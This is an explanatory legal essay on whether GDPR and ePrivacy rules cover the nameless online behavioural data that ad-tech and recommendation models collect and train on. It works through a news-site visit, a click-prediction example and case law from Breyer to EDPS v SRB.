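# Whether GDPR consent rules cover the online behavioural data that AI systems collect and learn from

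## How online behaviour becomes training data, and which legal questions it raises

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. It has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Much of what companies record about people online, such as which pages they open, which videos they stop halfway and which adverts they click, is stored under a number that stands for a browser or a phone, without a name. Companies use these records to choose adverts, articles and videos, and to train the machine-learning models behind those choices. Even before the GDPR existed, lawyers were arguing over whether data protection law covers such records and when a company needs consent to collect them.

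In advertising, the collection and use of online behavioural data is called behavioural targeting. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014), a thesis written while the GDPR was still a draft, divides it into five phases: collecting data, storing them, analysing them, disclosing them to others, and using them to target adverts. A system that learns adds a further step, using the person's response to the advert as a training example for the next version of the model.

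### One visit to a news site

Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, opens a news site to read about cycling. The article comes from the site's own server, but much of the rest of the page does not. Loading almost any website now means contacting tens or hundreds of other servers (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*), although the visitor sees only one address. One of those servers belongs to an ad exchange, a company that runs auctions for advertising space. It sends Marta's browser a cookie, a short piece of text, in this case "u-48213", that the browser stores and returns whenever it contacts the same server again. If her browser already has that cookie from a visit to another site, the exchange reads it.

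Browsers let only the domain that set a cookie read it, so other companies cannot see u-48213 directly. Companies get around this with cookie syncing. Suppose a bidder, a company that buys advertising space for shops, knows Marta's browser as "k-907". The exchange's code makes her browser request a file from the bidder's server, at a web address containing "u-48213". The browser sends the bidder's own cookie with the request, so the bidder receives both values and can record that they belong to the same browser. The two companies can then exchange records from server to server without involving Marta's laptop. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a 2018 estimate that 53 firms observed more than 91% of users' browsing, counting only the syncing that researchers could see. Browsers have since restricted third-party cookies, so the estimate is only a guide to how the industry worked at the time.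 Some trackers responded to the restrictions by getting site owners to edit their domain records so that the tracker's server appears under the site's own address.

Deleting the cookie may not help Marta much, because companies can also recognise her device by its fingerprint. A fingerprint is a combination of traits, such as browser version, fonts and screen size, that is rare enough to single out a device without storing anything on it. Companies have also used fingerprints to restore cookies that users had deleted. Studies from 2013 and 2014, cited by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, found fingerprinting on 4.4 to 5.5% of top websites. These figures are lower bounds, since fingerprinting is hard to see from outside. On phones, companies usually track people with an advertising identifier that the operating system supplies to apps.

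Each time Marta opens a page containing the exchange's code, the exchange logs a line with the ID u-48213, the time, the page address, the device type and the IP address. After a week there may be several hundred lines.

Meanwhile the news site has an empty advertising space beside the cycling article. In real-time bidding, an exchange auctions that space for this one page view while the page loads. It sends several potential buyers a bid request, typically containing the page address, the device type, a rough location and the ID. Each buyer replies with a price or doesn't bid, and the highest bidder's advert appears. The losing bidders have received the request too. The auction doesn't strictly need data about Marta. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, an exchange could auction the space based on the time of day, the country and the content of the page. In practice, though, bidders want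 to know who is looking.

### The click prediction

The bidder wants to know how likely Marta is to click on an advert for a bicycle shop. About the simplest model for this is a logistic regression, which adds up a score z and turns it into a probability p:

p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The weights below are illustrative. For a browser with no history, the score is z = −5, which gives p = 1/(1 + e^5), or about 0.7%. The bidder, however, has k-907 on file, matched to u-48213, with two interest signals: several cycling articles opened in the past week, which add 1.2 to the score, and prices viewed on a bicycle shop's website, which add 0.8. So z = −5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −3, and p is about 4.7%.

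That is a sevenfold increase, based on two facts. If the shop pays €2 for a click, showing the advert to an unknown browser is worth about 1.3 cents and showing it to Marta is worth about 9.5 cents. The bidder can therefore offer much more for her page view than a competitor that has never seen her browser.

The calculation uses neither Marta's name nor the ID. The ID is used only to retrieve the two signals, by linking this morning's page view with last week's. Some larger recommendation models also use the ID as an input, because they learn a separate set of numbers for each user ID. The news site's "read next" box can work in much the same way, without an auction. A model scores the available articles against Marta's history, and the page shows the highest-scoring ones.

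Suppose she clicks. The bidder adds a line to its training log with the two signals and the outcome, y = 1. When it next trains the model, an algorithm compares the outcome with the prediction and shifts each weight that was in play:

new weight = old weight + η(y − p)

Here η is the size of the step. With η = 0.1, which is large for a single example, the shift is 0.1 × (1 − 0.047), or about 0.095. The starting score moves from −5 to −4.905, the cycling signal from 1.2 to 1.295 and the price signal from 0.8 to 0.895. The next person with the same two signals gets a prediction of about 6.2% instead of 4.7%. If Marta had ignored the advert, each weight would have dropped by about 0.005.

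Real training runs do this over millions of lines or more, and any one person's effect is usually tiny. After training, the bidder has a few numbers, none labelled u-48213, and could delete the log while keeping the model.

### The legal vocabulary

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. Article 4(2) defines processing to cover almost anything done with that data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining, passing on and erasing it. If the lines in the exchange's log are personal data, copying them into a training set is also processing.

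Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, for instance a cloud company that only stores the bidder's logs. An organisation's role depends on what it does, regardless of what a contract calls it, and there can be several controllers along one chain. The bidder that keeps Marta's click to improve its own model has chosen that purpose itself, which suggests it is a controller for the training, even though the exchange supplied the data.

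A controller needs a legal basis for what it does. Article 6(1) has six:

- consent, where the person has agreed to the use of their data for one or more specific purposes;
- contract, where the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps the person has asked for before signing one;
- legal obligation, where a law requires the processing;
- vital interests, where someone's life or physical safety depends on it;
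- public task, where it is necessary for official authority or a task in the public interest;
- legitimate interest, where it is necessary for an interest of the controller or of someone else, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh it.

Consent has no priority in this list, so a company with another valid basis does not need it. Much everyday processing, such as payroll, deliveries and tax records, is done without consent. For commercial advertising and recommendation, the realistic options are consent, contract and legitimate interest.

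Cookies also fall under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive (the "ePrivacy rule"), which requires consent to store or read information on a user's device unless an exception applies. The rule protects the device, so it applies whether or not the information is personal data.

### The order of the questions

Public argument about tracking tends to run these rules together, as if a cookie banner settled everything. For Marta's visit it helps to take them one at a time:

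1. Did anyone access her device? The exchange did when it set or read the cookie, and that brings in the ePrivacy rule.
2. Are the records personal data, and for whom? No one in the chain has used her name, so this turns on whether telling her browser apart from others is enough. It may also turn on which company is holding the log.
3. Which legal basis applies? Each controller needs one for each purpose, and choosing an advert is a different purpose from improving a model.
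4. If the basis is consent, was it valid? Marta may have clicked "accept" on a banner that named hundreds of companies.
5. Does any of this reach training? The log may be personal data while the model's weights are not, and a defect in the collection may or may not carry over to what a company builds from it.

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. A news site that records on its own servers what logged-in subscribers read holds a lot of personal data, but it may have collected their reading history without accessing anyone's device. A cookie that stores a language choice is placed on the device but may reveal almost nothing about its owner. And Marta's "accept" could be valid for the exchange's cookie without covering the bidder's training run a month later.

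### Companies outside the EU

Many of the companies in such a chain are American or Asian. If they have an establishment in the EU and process data in the context of its activities, the GDPR applies under Article 3(1). If they have no establishment there, Article 3(2) still applies the GDPR to their processing of the personal data of people in the EU when it relates to offering those people goods or services (point (a)) or monitoring their behaviour within the EU (point (b)). Under Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, whether processing counts as monitoring depends on whether people are tracked on the internet, including the potential later use of profiling to predict their preferences, behaviour and attitudes. Marta's click predictor fits that description closely. However, Article 3 matters only if her data are personal, and it does not determine whether they are.

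A long British dispute about Clearview AI concerns how broadly the term "monitoring" applies. Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells police and security agencies a search engine for them. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same wording on this point. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview about £7.5 million and ordered it to stop. In 2023 a first tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reversed that decision and sent the case back for a ruling on the alleged breaches.

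The Upper Tribunal held that a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby is monitoring behaviour even if no one ever watches the recording, because the hotel makes it possible to watch it later. It rejected Clearview's argument that monitoring must be active, meaning that someone has to look at the data, analyse them or otherwise put them to use. It added that this argument was hard to reconcile with guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, which give online tracking through cookies as an example of monitoring. Clearview also pointed out that it sorted its files by face, not by behaviour. The tribunal thought this misconceived, since anyone who wants to monitor behaviour will organise the data by person. An advertising log that files its entries under an identifier such as u-48213 is also organised by person.

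The judges also held that Article 3(2)(b) covers a controller whose processing is "related to" monitoring that a different controller carries out. If so, the GDPR could well apply to a model developer outside the EU that never sets a cookie but buys click logs about people in Lisbon from a company that does. This is an inference from a case about facial recognition, and a UK tribunal's reading does not bind EU courts. The reading is not final in the UK either. Clearview obtained permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to an update in the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) dates the hearing to 19 to 21 October 2026, and *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview still maintained there that its technology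 does not monitor behaviour. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

### The pending reform

Several of these rules may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees are jointly responsible for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Parliament should have its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only then, and Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the result.

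The part of the reform on the GDPR and ePrivacy is still pending in December 2026, although a companion proposal amending the EU's AI Act has already become law. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the reform, described the GDPR and ePrivacy part as pending in July. The existing GDPR and ePrivacy Directive govern Marta's visit until the two chambers agree on a text and it takes effect.

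## Whether a person can be identified without a name

None of the companies behind Marta's page view knows her name. The GDPR covers their records only if those records relate to an identified or identifiable person, so whether it covers them depends on what "identify" means, and the regulation does not define the word.

The GDPR addresses identification without a name most directly in Article 4(1), which treats people as identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, especially by an identifier. Its examples are a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, and factors specific to someone's physical, genetic, economic or social identity, among others. The list in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, did not include names, location data or online identifiers. The EU legislature added them when companies and regulators were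 already arguing about tracking.

Two recitals go further. Under recital 26, anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the controller or anyone else to identify that person. Under recital 30, devices and apps give people online identifiers, such as IP addresses and cookie IDs, which leave traces. Combined with unique identifiers and other information that servers receive, those traces "may be used to create profiles of the natural persons and identify them".

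Purtova points out in *From knowing by name to targeting* (2022) that recital 30 of the GDPR leaves open whether an identifier other than a name, such as a cookie identifier, already identifies someone or only makes identification possible later. If identification happens later, the recital also leaves open what would complete it.

### The argument in three premises

The case for treating tracking data as personal runs as follows:

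1. Data are personal if they relate to an identified or identifiable living person.
2. To identify someone is to distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.
3. Behavioural tracking distinguishes people in this way.

So tracking data are personal data.

Premise 1 comes from Article 4(1), which also requires that the data "relate to" the person. A browsing history meets this requirement because it describes what somebody did. Premise 3 describes the purpose of the technology. The bidder in Marta's example would pay several times more to show an advert to her than to an unknown browser, and it can do so only because k-907 distinguishes her from everyone else.

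Nearly all the disagreement is about premise 2, which equates identifying a person with singling them out. The rival view is that identifying someone means establishing their civil identity, the one tied to a name, an address or a passport number. If so, the ID u-48213 identifies nobody, and the exchange's log is personal data only if someone is reasonably likely to trace it to a named individual.

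Rejecting premise 2 would not free the advertising industry from the GDPR altogether. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016) argues in *Singling out people without knowing their names* that it is often fairly easy to tie a name to a nameless profile. If Marta logs in to a shop with her email address, the shop can attach her name to whatever it has stored under her cookie. But a company that avoided names, and had no realistic way of finding them out, could keep a record of someone's reading for years without having any obligations to that person under the regulation.

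### The case for singling out

The broad reading is older than the GDPR. In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the EDPB later replaced, published an opinion on the concept of personal data, which Purtova quotes at length. The Working Party considered a person identified when he or she is "distinguished" from all other members of a group. It accepted that this is usually done by name, but thought a name was not always necessary. Web tracking tools, for example, can pick out a computer and, through it, the person using it. The Working Party also stressed that whether a description identifies someone depends on context. "The man in a black suit" is useless for finding someone in a whole country, but it may be enough among the people waiting at one traffic light.

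The opinion was influential but never binding. When the EDPB took over in 2018, it formally endorsed some of the Working Party's opinions, but not this one.

Zuiderveen Borgesius defends the same reading against the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the advertising industry's trade association, which had told internet users that the data did not identify them "in the real world" and that companies analysed their browsing anonymously. He answers that computer scientists would call such a profile pseudonymous, since a code still stands for one individual. A name is only one of the identifiers that a company can attach to a profile, and it is not the most practical one for behavioural targeting, because an exchange delivers adverts to a code such as u-48213 and cannot deliver them to "Marta". Many of the privacy risks are the same with or without the name, and data protection law exists to protect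 privacy and fairness when others use information about people.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum similarly argued in 1999 that anonymity had been valuable because it kept people out of reach. Nobody could knock on an anonymous author's door and demand an explanation or a payment. Withholding a name used to be enough to stay out of reach, but technology has made it possible to reach people without their names. Purtova infers that if being anonymous means being out of reach, then identifying someone means reaching them.

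She combines this with earlier classifications by the legal scholar Ronald Leenes and the sociologist Gary Marx to distinguish five kinds of identification. She added the last one, targeting, herself.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Works on a later visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | A register links an identifier to a civil identity | An internet provider matches an IP address to a subscriber | Yes |
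| Recognition | An identifier shows that this is someone seen before | The exchange reads u-48213 for the second time | Yes |
| Session | A short-lived identifier follows one interaction | A shop remembers a basket until the browser closes | No |
| Classification | A system puts someone in an existing category | A billboard camera guesses "woman, aged 30 to 40" | No |
| Targeting | A system picks one person out of a group at a single moment | A site adapts its page to the unusual mix of details a browser is transmitting | No |

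If identifying someone means distinguishing them from others, four of these always count. Classification is the exception, because a category may contain thousands of people. It can still distinguish someone in a small enough group, as calling someone a redhead might in a classroom. A category can also become personal data when a company attaches it to someone it has already singled out by other means.

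English courts, whose decisions do not bind the EU's courts, have reasoned similarly. In *Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015), the Court of Appeal thought that browser data Google collected with cookies identified users directly, even without naming them, because the data singled them out. The court was deciding only whether the claim was arguable, so it did not settle the point. In *Bridges* (2019), the High Court held that a police facial recognition system processed a passer-by's personal data even before comparing his face with a watch list, because the image "individuates him from all others".

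The EDPB has now taken up the broad reading in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Paragraph 19 of the draft is almost the same as premise 2: to identify people is to distinguish them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. Names, ID numbers and reference codes can all do this, and so can a combination of attributes that is unique in its context. Paragraph 23 lists IP addresses as simple identifiers, alongside names and social security numbers. Under paragraph 25, an identifier that belongs to a thing, such as a phone's hardware address, can still identify the person using it.

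Example 6 in the draft applies this to advertising. Several websites use the same outside company to target adverts. They send it the pages each visitor opened and a pseudonym derived from the fingerprint of the visitor's device, but no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The company uses the pseudonym to link visits across the sites, build profiles and choose adverts. The EDPB concludes that the fingerprint and the pseudonym each allow both the websites and the advertising company to identify visitors, even though the company never deals with them directly. The company tells visitors apart and treats them differently.

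Example 6 leaves out every detail that could easily lead to a name, so it tests premise 2 more cleanly than most real advertising systems would. Marta's bidder, which holds k-907 and her interest signals, is in much the same position as the company in the example. In paragraph 50, the EDPB adds that data are plainly not anonymous if someone is clearly using them to evaluate or influence a specific individual. If the final text keeps these passages, regulators will have little reason to treat an ordinary tracking profile as anonymous for the company that uses it for targeting. The courts could still disagree, because EDPB guidelines do not bind them.

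### The case against

One objection to treating singling out as identification is that the words "singling out" do not appear in Article 4(1). They appear in recital 26, and a recital helps to interpret the articles but cannot add to them. The recital also describes singling out as one of the means somebody might use *to identify* a person, which would seem to make it something less than identification. Purtova supports the broad reading but concedes that the recital's wording supports this objection, and that the mere possibility of singling someone out may therefore not be enough to make that person identifiable.

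The grammar of recital 26 doesn't rule out the broad reading, though. Signing is a means of accepting a contract, and whoever signs has accepted it. In the same way, singling someone out could be one way of identifying them. Supporters of the broad reading can also rely on Article 4(1), which lists "online identifier" alongside "name" as something by which a person can be identified. That is a better argument than anything in recital 26, but it isn't conclusive, because the article does not provide that every online identifier identifies someone in every setting. The text allows both readings and somewhat favours the broad one.

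The most serious legal difficulty comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR is binding. *Breyer* (2016) concerned visitor logs that German federal websites kept. The Court wrote that a dynamic IP address, one that can change with each connection, does not relate to an "identified natural person", because it does not directly reveal who owns the computer or who else might be using it. The Court then found that the visitor could still be identifiable through information that the internet provider held. But the legal scholar Peter Davis, whose argument Purtova sets out, argued that the finding about "identified" implies that distinguishing a person is not the same as identifying them, since the whole function of an IP address is to tell one connection from another. Because "identifiable" only means that identification is possible, the narrow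 meaning applies to that word too.

Purtova replies that the Court was considering logs kept after the visit. While someone is browsing, the IP address points directly to them, since the website uses it to send them the page. Once the connection ends and the address may pass to another customer, the website needs further information to link the address to that visitor. On this reading, *Breyer* does not rule out identification by IP address during the visit. She adds that the Court has repeatedly interpreted data protection law to give people effective and complete protection, which a rule limited to names would not provide.

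The reply is possible but a little strained, because the Court's stated reason, that the address did not reveal who the person was, would have been just as true during the visit. Two other points do more to limit how far the case counts against identification without a name. First, the Court introduced the point as "common ground", so it was recording what the parties agreed on and had not heard argument about what "identify" means. Second, a cookie ID does not expire with the connection, as a dynamic IP address may. The exchange can recognise u-48213 next week, so the broken link that Purtova relies on would not exist in Marta's case.

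Others worry that the law would cover too much. Purtova herself gave this worry its usual name in a 2018 article, *The Law of Everything*, in which she argued that the concept of personal data was growing so broad that the law might become unworkable. More and more objects collect data, and more and more of those data can affect somebody. If identifying includes picking a person out for a single moment, an automatic door that opens for whoever steps in front of it looks like a borderline case. Companies that track phones through Wi-Fi signals have refused requests for access to data by saying they cannot identify the person asking, which Article 11 of the GDPR allows in some circumstances. If singling out is identification, Purtova argues, companies cannot give that reason while they can reach the device, and they would have to put significant effort into systems that let a device send such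 requests itself.

Part of the answer is that data can fall under the GDPR without requiring consent, since a company may have another legal basis. The EDPB's version of premise 2 also requires that someone could treat the person differently, and it disregards a likelihood of identification that is insignificant in reality. These limits exclude much harmless data, but they do little to narrow the law's reach over advertising and recommendation, where treating people differently is the aim. The objection therefore has some force against the GDPR as a whole, but it is a weak reason to exclude tracking profiles, which are close to the centre of what the law was meant to regulate. Purtova ends by suggesting that the law instead regulate practices such as surveillance, profiling and personalisation directly, so that nobody would need to decide whether the person affected was identifiable.

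The dispute continued while the EDPB was preparing its draft. At a stakeholder meeting on anonymisation and pseudonymisation, some participants asked the board to reconsider the singling-out criterion (EDPB, 2026). Others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because they can be used to act on individuals, for instance by targeting adverts at them. The board kept the criterion. Parliament and the Council could still settle the point in the Digital Omnibus, and one commentary in the National Law Review proposes that any new definition of personal data reflect singling out.

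### What the Court decided in IAB Europe

The CJEU judgment most relevant to tracking is *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024). IAB Europe is a Belgian non-profit association that represents digital advertising companies. It drew up the Transparency and Consent Framework, the rules and technical standards behind many of Europe's cookie banners. When a visitor makes a choice in such a banner, the software encodes it as a row of letters and characters, the TC String, and shares it with data brokers and advertising platforms so that they know what the visitor has accepted or refused. As Lodie (2024) explains in a blog post, the software also places a cookie on the visitor's device, and companies can link the cookie and the string to the visitor's IP address.

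After complaints that began in 2019, the Belgian data protection authority decided in February 2022 that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a controller for it. The authority fined IAB Europe and ordered changes. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that the string was not specific to one user, that only other participants could combine it with an IP address, and that IAB Europe had no access to its members' data. The Brussels court of appeal referred the questions to the CJEU, which ruled on 7 March 2024.

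On the first question, the CJEU held that the string is personal data where someone can, by reasonable means, associate it with an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device. It reasoned that the string contains nothing that directly identifies anyone, but relates to a person because it records a specific user's preferences. Combining it with an IP address or similar identifier makes it possible to profile that user and identify them, a point for which the Court found support in recital 30. The Court reached this conclusion even though IAB Europe could not combine the data on its own, because its members apparently had to give it the necessary information on request. It left the Brussels court to verify that they did.

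Under the second holding, an association that sets binding rules for how its members store and share consent data is a joint controller with them if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps determine why and how it takes place. It can be a joint controller even without access to the data. But it is not automatically responsible for what websites and advertisers do afterwards, such as targeting adverts based on the recorded preferences.

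The first holding gives considerable support to premise 2. The Court described a string of characters that, combined with an IP address, yields a profile, and it called the result identification without mentioning a name. On a natural reading, the Court treats the search for the person as complete once it reaches the IP address.

Opponents can reply that the Court relied on *Breyer*, where an IP address mattered because an internet provider could connect it to a subscriber. The user in *IAB Europe* may have been identifiable for the same reason, because the data could eventually be linked to a name. The judgment does not exclude this, since the Court never explained what it meant by "identify". It quoted the phrase "singling out" from recital 26, but only to show that one company need not hold all the identifying information. IAB Europe took the ruling mainly as confirmation that whether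 data are personal for an organisation depends on its ability to link them to a person. That reading leaves open whether the link must lead to a name.

The Court's other judgments do not settle the question. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011) it called IP addresses personal data because they allow users to be "precisely identified", which fits either view. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) was mainly about whose perspective matters in deciding whether a person is identifiable. The EDPB cites case law for most of the legal propositions in this part of its July 2026 draft, but none for the definition in paragraph 19. As of December 2026, the Court appears not to have squarely adopted singling out as the meaning of identification. Such a ruling would probably require a case like the EDPB's Example 6, with a lasting identifier and no realistic way to learn the person's name. *Breyer* and *IAB Europe* both involved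 IP addresses, so the Court could decide them without choosing between the two views.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose Marta opens the news site in a private window, reads one article and closes it. The browser discards its cookies and the site cannot recognise her again. While the page is open, though, the site can tell her connection from the others and could show her a different headline or price. The EDPB's definition requires this ability to exist "within a given context" but not to last, so her data are probably personal during the visit. Purtova would call this session or targeting identification. Regulators have disagreed about such brief contacts. Purtova notes that in 2017 and 2018 the Dutch authority treated billboards that analyse the faces of passers-by as processing personal data, while the Irish authority and reportedly the Bavarian one took the opposite view. After the visit,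 whether Marta can be identified depends on what the site has kept. A count of how many people read the article identifies nobody, but a log entry with the IP address raises the dispute over *Breyer* again.

When a family shares a tablet, its advertising ID distinguishes the household from all others but does not distinguish the father from his daughter, and the history stored under it mixes his cycling articles with her cartoons. Taken literally, the company has singled out a group of four. There are still good reasons to treat the record as personal data. Usually only one person is holding the tablet when an advert appears, and the advert reaches that person. The EDPB requires only that the result be close and reliable enough to let someone distinguish people and treat them differently, and a profile that switches from cartoons to cycling at nine every evening may well meet that standard.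 The company also cannot tell from its logs how many people use each tablet. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous records counts as personal as a whole unless the company handles the two parts separately, which it can't do if it doesn't know which is which. Access requests are then awkward, because a father who asks for a copy of the data also receives a list of what his daughter watched.

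If the news site shows the same bicycle advert to everyone who opens the cycling article, a simple form of contextual advertising, the choice of advert doesn't distinguish one reader from another, and premise 3 fails. The GDPR may still apply to readers' IP addresses, which the server needs to deliver the page and may log, but choosing the advert involves no behavioural data. This can change as sellers add details such as city, device type and time of day. Each detail shrinks the group of people who share the combination, and enough of them together can leave only one person. Limiting how often the same person sees an advert also usually requires an identifier, which amounts to recognition in Purtova's sense.

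Finally, a row in a dataset can be unique without allowing anyone to single out the person it describes. Say the news site prepares a file for researchers with one row per reader, giving only the number of articles opened on each of ten topics in a year. One row shows 212 articles on cycling and three on opera, and no other row matches it. The file contains no IDs, dates or addresses, and the site has deleted the original log. If nobody can tell whose row it is, nobody can use it to send that reader an advert or charge them a different price, so the reader is not identified under the EDPB's definition. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a blog post on the draft, welcomes this as a sign that uniqueness alone does not determine whether a person is identified. The law firm William Fry likewise interprets the draft's test as whether a unique record makes it possible to single someone out in practice.

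However, the condition that nobody can act on the row is strict. The EDPB warns against relying on a company's lack of motivation, so the site must have no realistic means of finding the reader, even if it has no interest in doing so. If it had kept the original log, it could identify the reader by searching for the account with 212 cycling articles and three on opera.

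## Identifiable by whom: the same data in different hands

Suppose the news site did keep its original log and sends the file of yearly reading totals to a university. The site can still find the cycling and opera reader, but the researchers can't, because they have only the file. On the absolute approach, the file is personal data for both, because somebody can identify the reader. On the relative approach, it can be personal data for the site and anonymous for the researchers, because the answer depends on the means each has to identify the reader.

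Recital 26 can be read to support either side. It covers the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, and supporters of the absolute approach take "another person" to mean anyone. The Article 29 Working Party came close to this view in its 2014 opinion on anonymisation. In its example, an organisation collects data on people's journeys and gives others a copy without direct identifiers. The Working Party considered the individual journeys personal data for every recipient as long as the organisation or anyone else still had the raw data.

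Under the absolute approach, data stays protected whoever holds it. A company cannot escape its duties by having a partner keep the key, and Marta doesn't have to work out who holds which information. But researchers would owe duties to people they have no way of finding, and very little data about people would fall outside the law, since someone can usually decode a record.

The CJEU has chosen the relative approach, but in a form that often leads to the same result.

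### From Breyer to OC v Commission

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the federal government to stop its websites from keeping his IP address after each visit. The websites had the address and the time of the visit, and only his internet provider could match them to a subscriber. In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU considered whether the website operator could identify a visitor, alone or with help from others. Such help does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

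German law did not let the provider hand over the name directly. But if someone attacked the website, the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider in order to prosecute. The Court accepted this as a means reasonably likely to be used and left the German court to confirm that the law allowed it. If it did, the address was personal data for the government. Nobody had to show that the government had ever obtained a name this way, or that Breyer had attacked anything. In its July 2026 draft on anonymisation, the EDPB generalises the point to say that any way the law provides to obtain the missing information always counts as a means reasonably likely to be used.

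In *Scania* (2023), a German association of parts wholesalers sued the Swedish truck maker Scania, partly to obtain vehicle identification numbers, which manufacturers assign to each vehicle. EU law requires manufacturers to share repair information with independent garages and parts dealers, and one question was whether the GDPR allowed Scania to hand over the numbers. The CJEU held that such a number is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it with a person. A registration certificate, for example, shows the number beside the holder's name and address. If the dealers could make that connection, the numbers were personal data for them and "indirectly" for Scania too, even if Scania could identify nobody. The Court left the German court to decide whether the dealers could. Either way, Scania could not refuse on GDPR grounds,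 because its duty to share the numbers gave it a legal basis for doing so.

The GDPR may still cover data when the company holding it can't identify the people in it. If the company gives the data to someone who can, the recipient's means of identifying them also count in deciding whether the data is personal for the company.

The third case concerned a 2020 press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office announced that it had uncovered a grant fraud involving a Greek scientist. The release left out her name but mentioned that she was young, that her father worked at the university involved, and that the grant was about €1.1 million. She sued for damages, and the EU's General Court found that readers could not identify her from the text. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the CJEU overturned that finding. It reasoned that indirect identification normally requires extra information, which can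 come from another source, such as the funding body's website. The law also sets no conditions on who must be able to identify the person. The EDPB emphasises the audience. A press release is meant for journalists, some of whom are much better than the average reader at finding people, so the publisher has to consider what they could find out.

Under these three judgments, the relevant means of identification extend well beyond an organisation's own files. None of the cases required a ruling on what happens when a company deliberately removes the names from data and gives the result to someone who cannot restore them.

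### What EDPS v SRB decided

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular Español failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensating them. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's resolution. Each comment carried a code instead of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some former shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed that the SRB should have told them.

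The General Court annulled the supervisor's decision in 2023. On 4 September 2025 the CJEU set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The EDPB had intervened in support of the supervisor and the European Commission in support of the SRB, according to the Official Journal notice (Court of Justice of the EU, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

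The SRB lost on the duty to inform. A controller that collects data from people has to tell them who will receive it. The SRB argued that it did not have to tell people about Deloitte if the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands. The Court rejected this argument, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). The duty is part of the relationship between the person and the controller, and it concerns the data as collected, before any transfer. Whether people are identifiable must therefore be judged at the time of collection and from the controller's point of view. The SRB knew who the commenters were, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

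The Court agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person. Replacing names with codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data are then anonymous for that recipient. But the recipient must be unable to undo the coding or to identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with information it already has.

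The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions, because the dispute was about the SRB's duty, which did not depend on Deloitte's position. The case therefore does not establish that the coded comments were anonymous for Deloitte, or that coding makes data anonymous in general. The judgment does rule out the pure absolute approach, so a regulator can no longer treat data as personal in a recipient's hands merely because the sender has kept the key.

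The Court also repeated the point from *Scania* that if it cannot be ruled out that a recipient has reasonable means of linking pseudonymised data to a person, the data count as personal both for the transfer and for anything the recipient then does with them.

### Which means count

The EDPB accepts the relative approach in its draft. It tells organisations to work out for whom the data are meant to be anonymous, and then to examine whether each of those parties could identify people from the data. The relevant factors include how detailed the data are, what other information the parties could get and at what cost, and what technology is available now or reasonably foreseeable.

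An organisation's means of identifying people include those it can buy. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company strips identifiers from data for a business partner and finds that one technique would still reveal who the people are. The partner doesn't know how to use the technique but could easily hire someone who does, so the technique counts as one of the partner's means.

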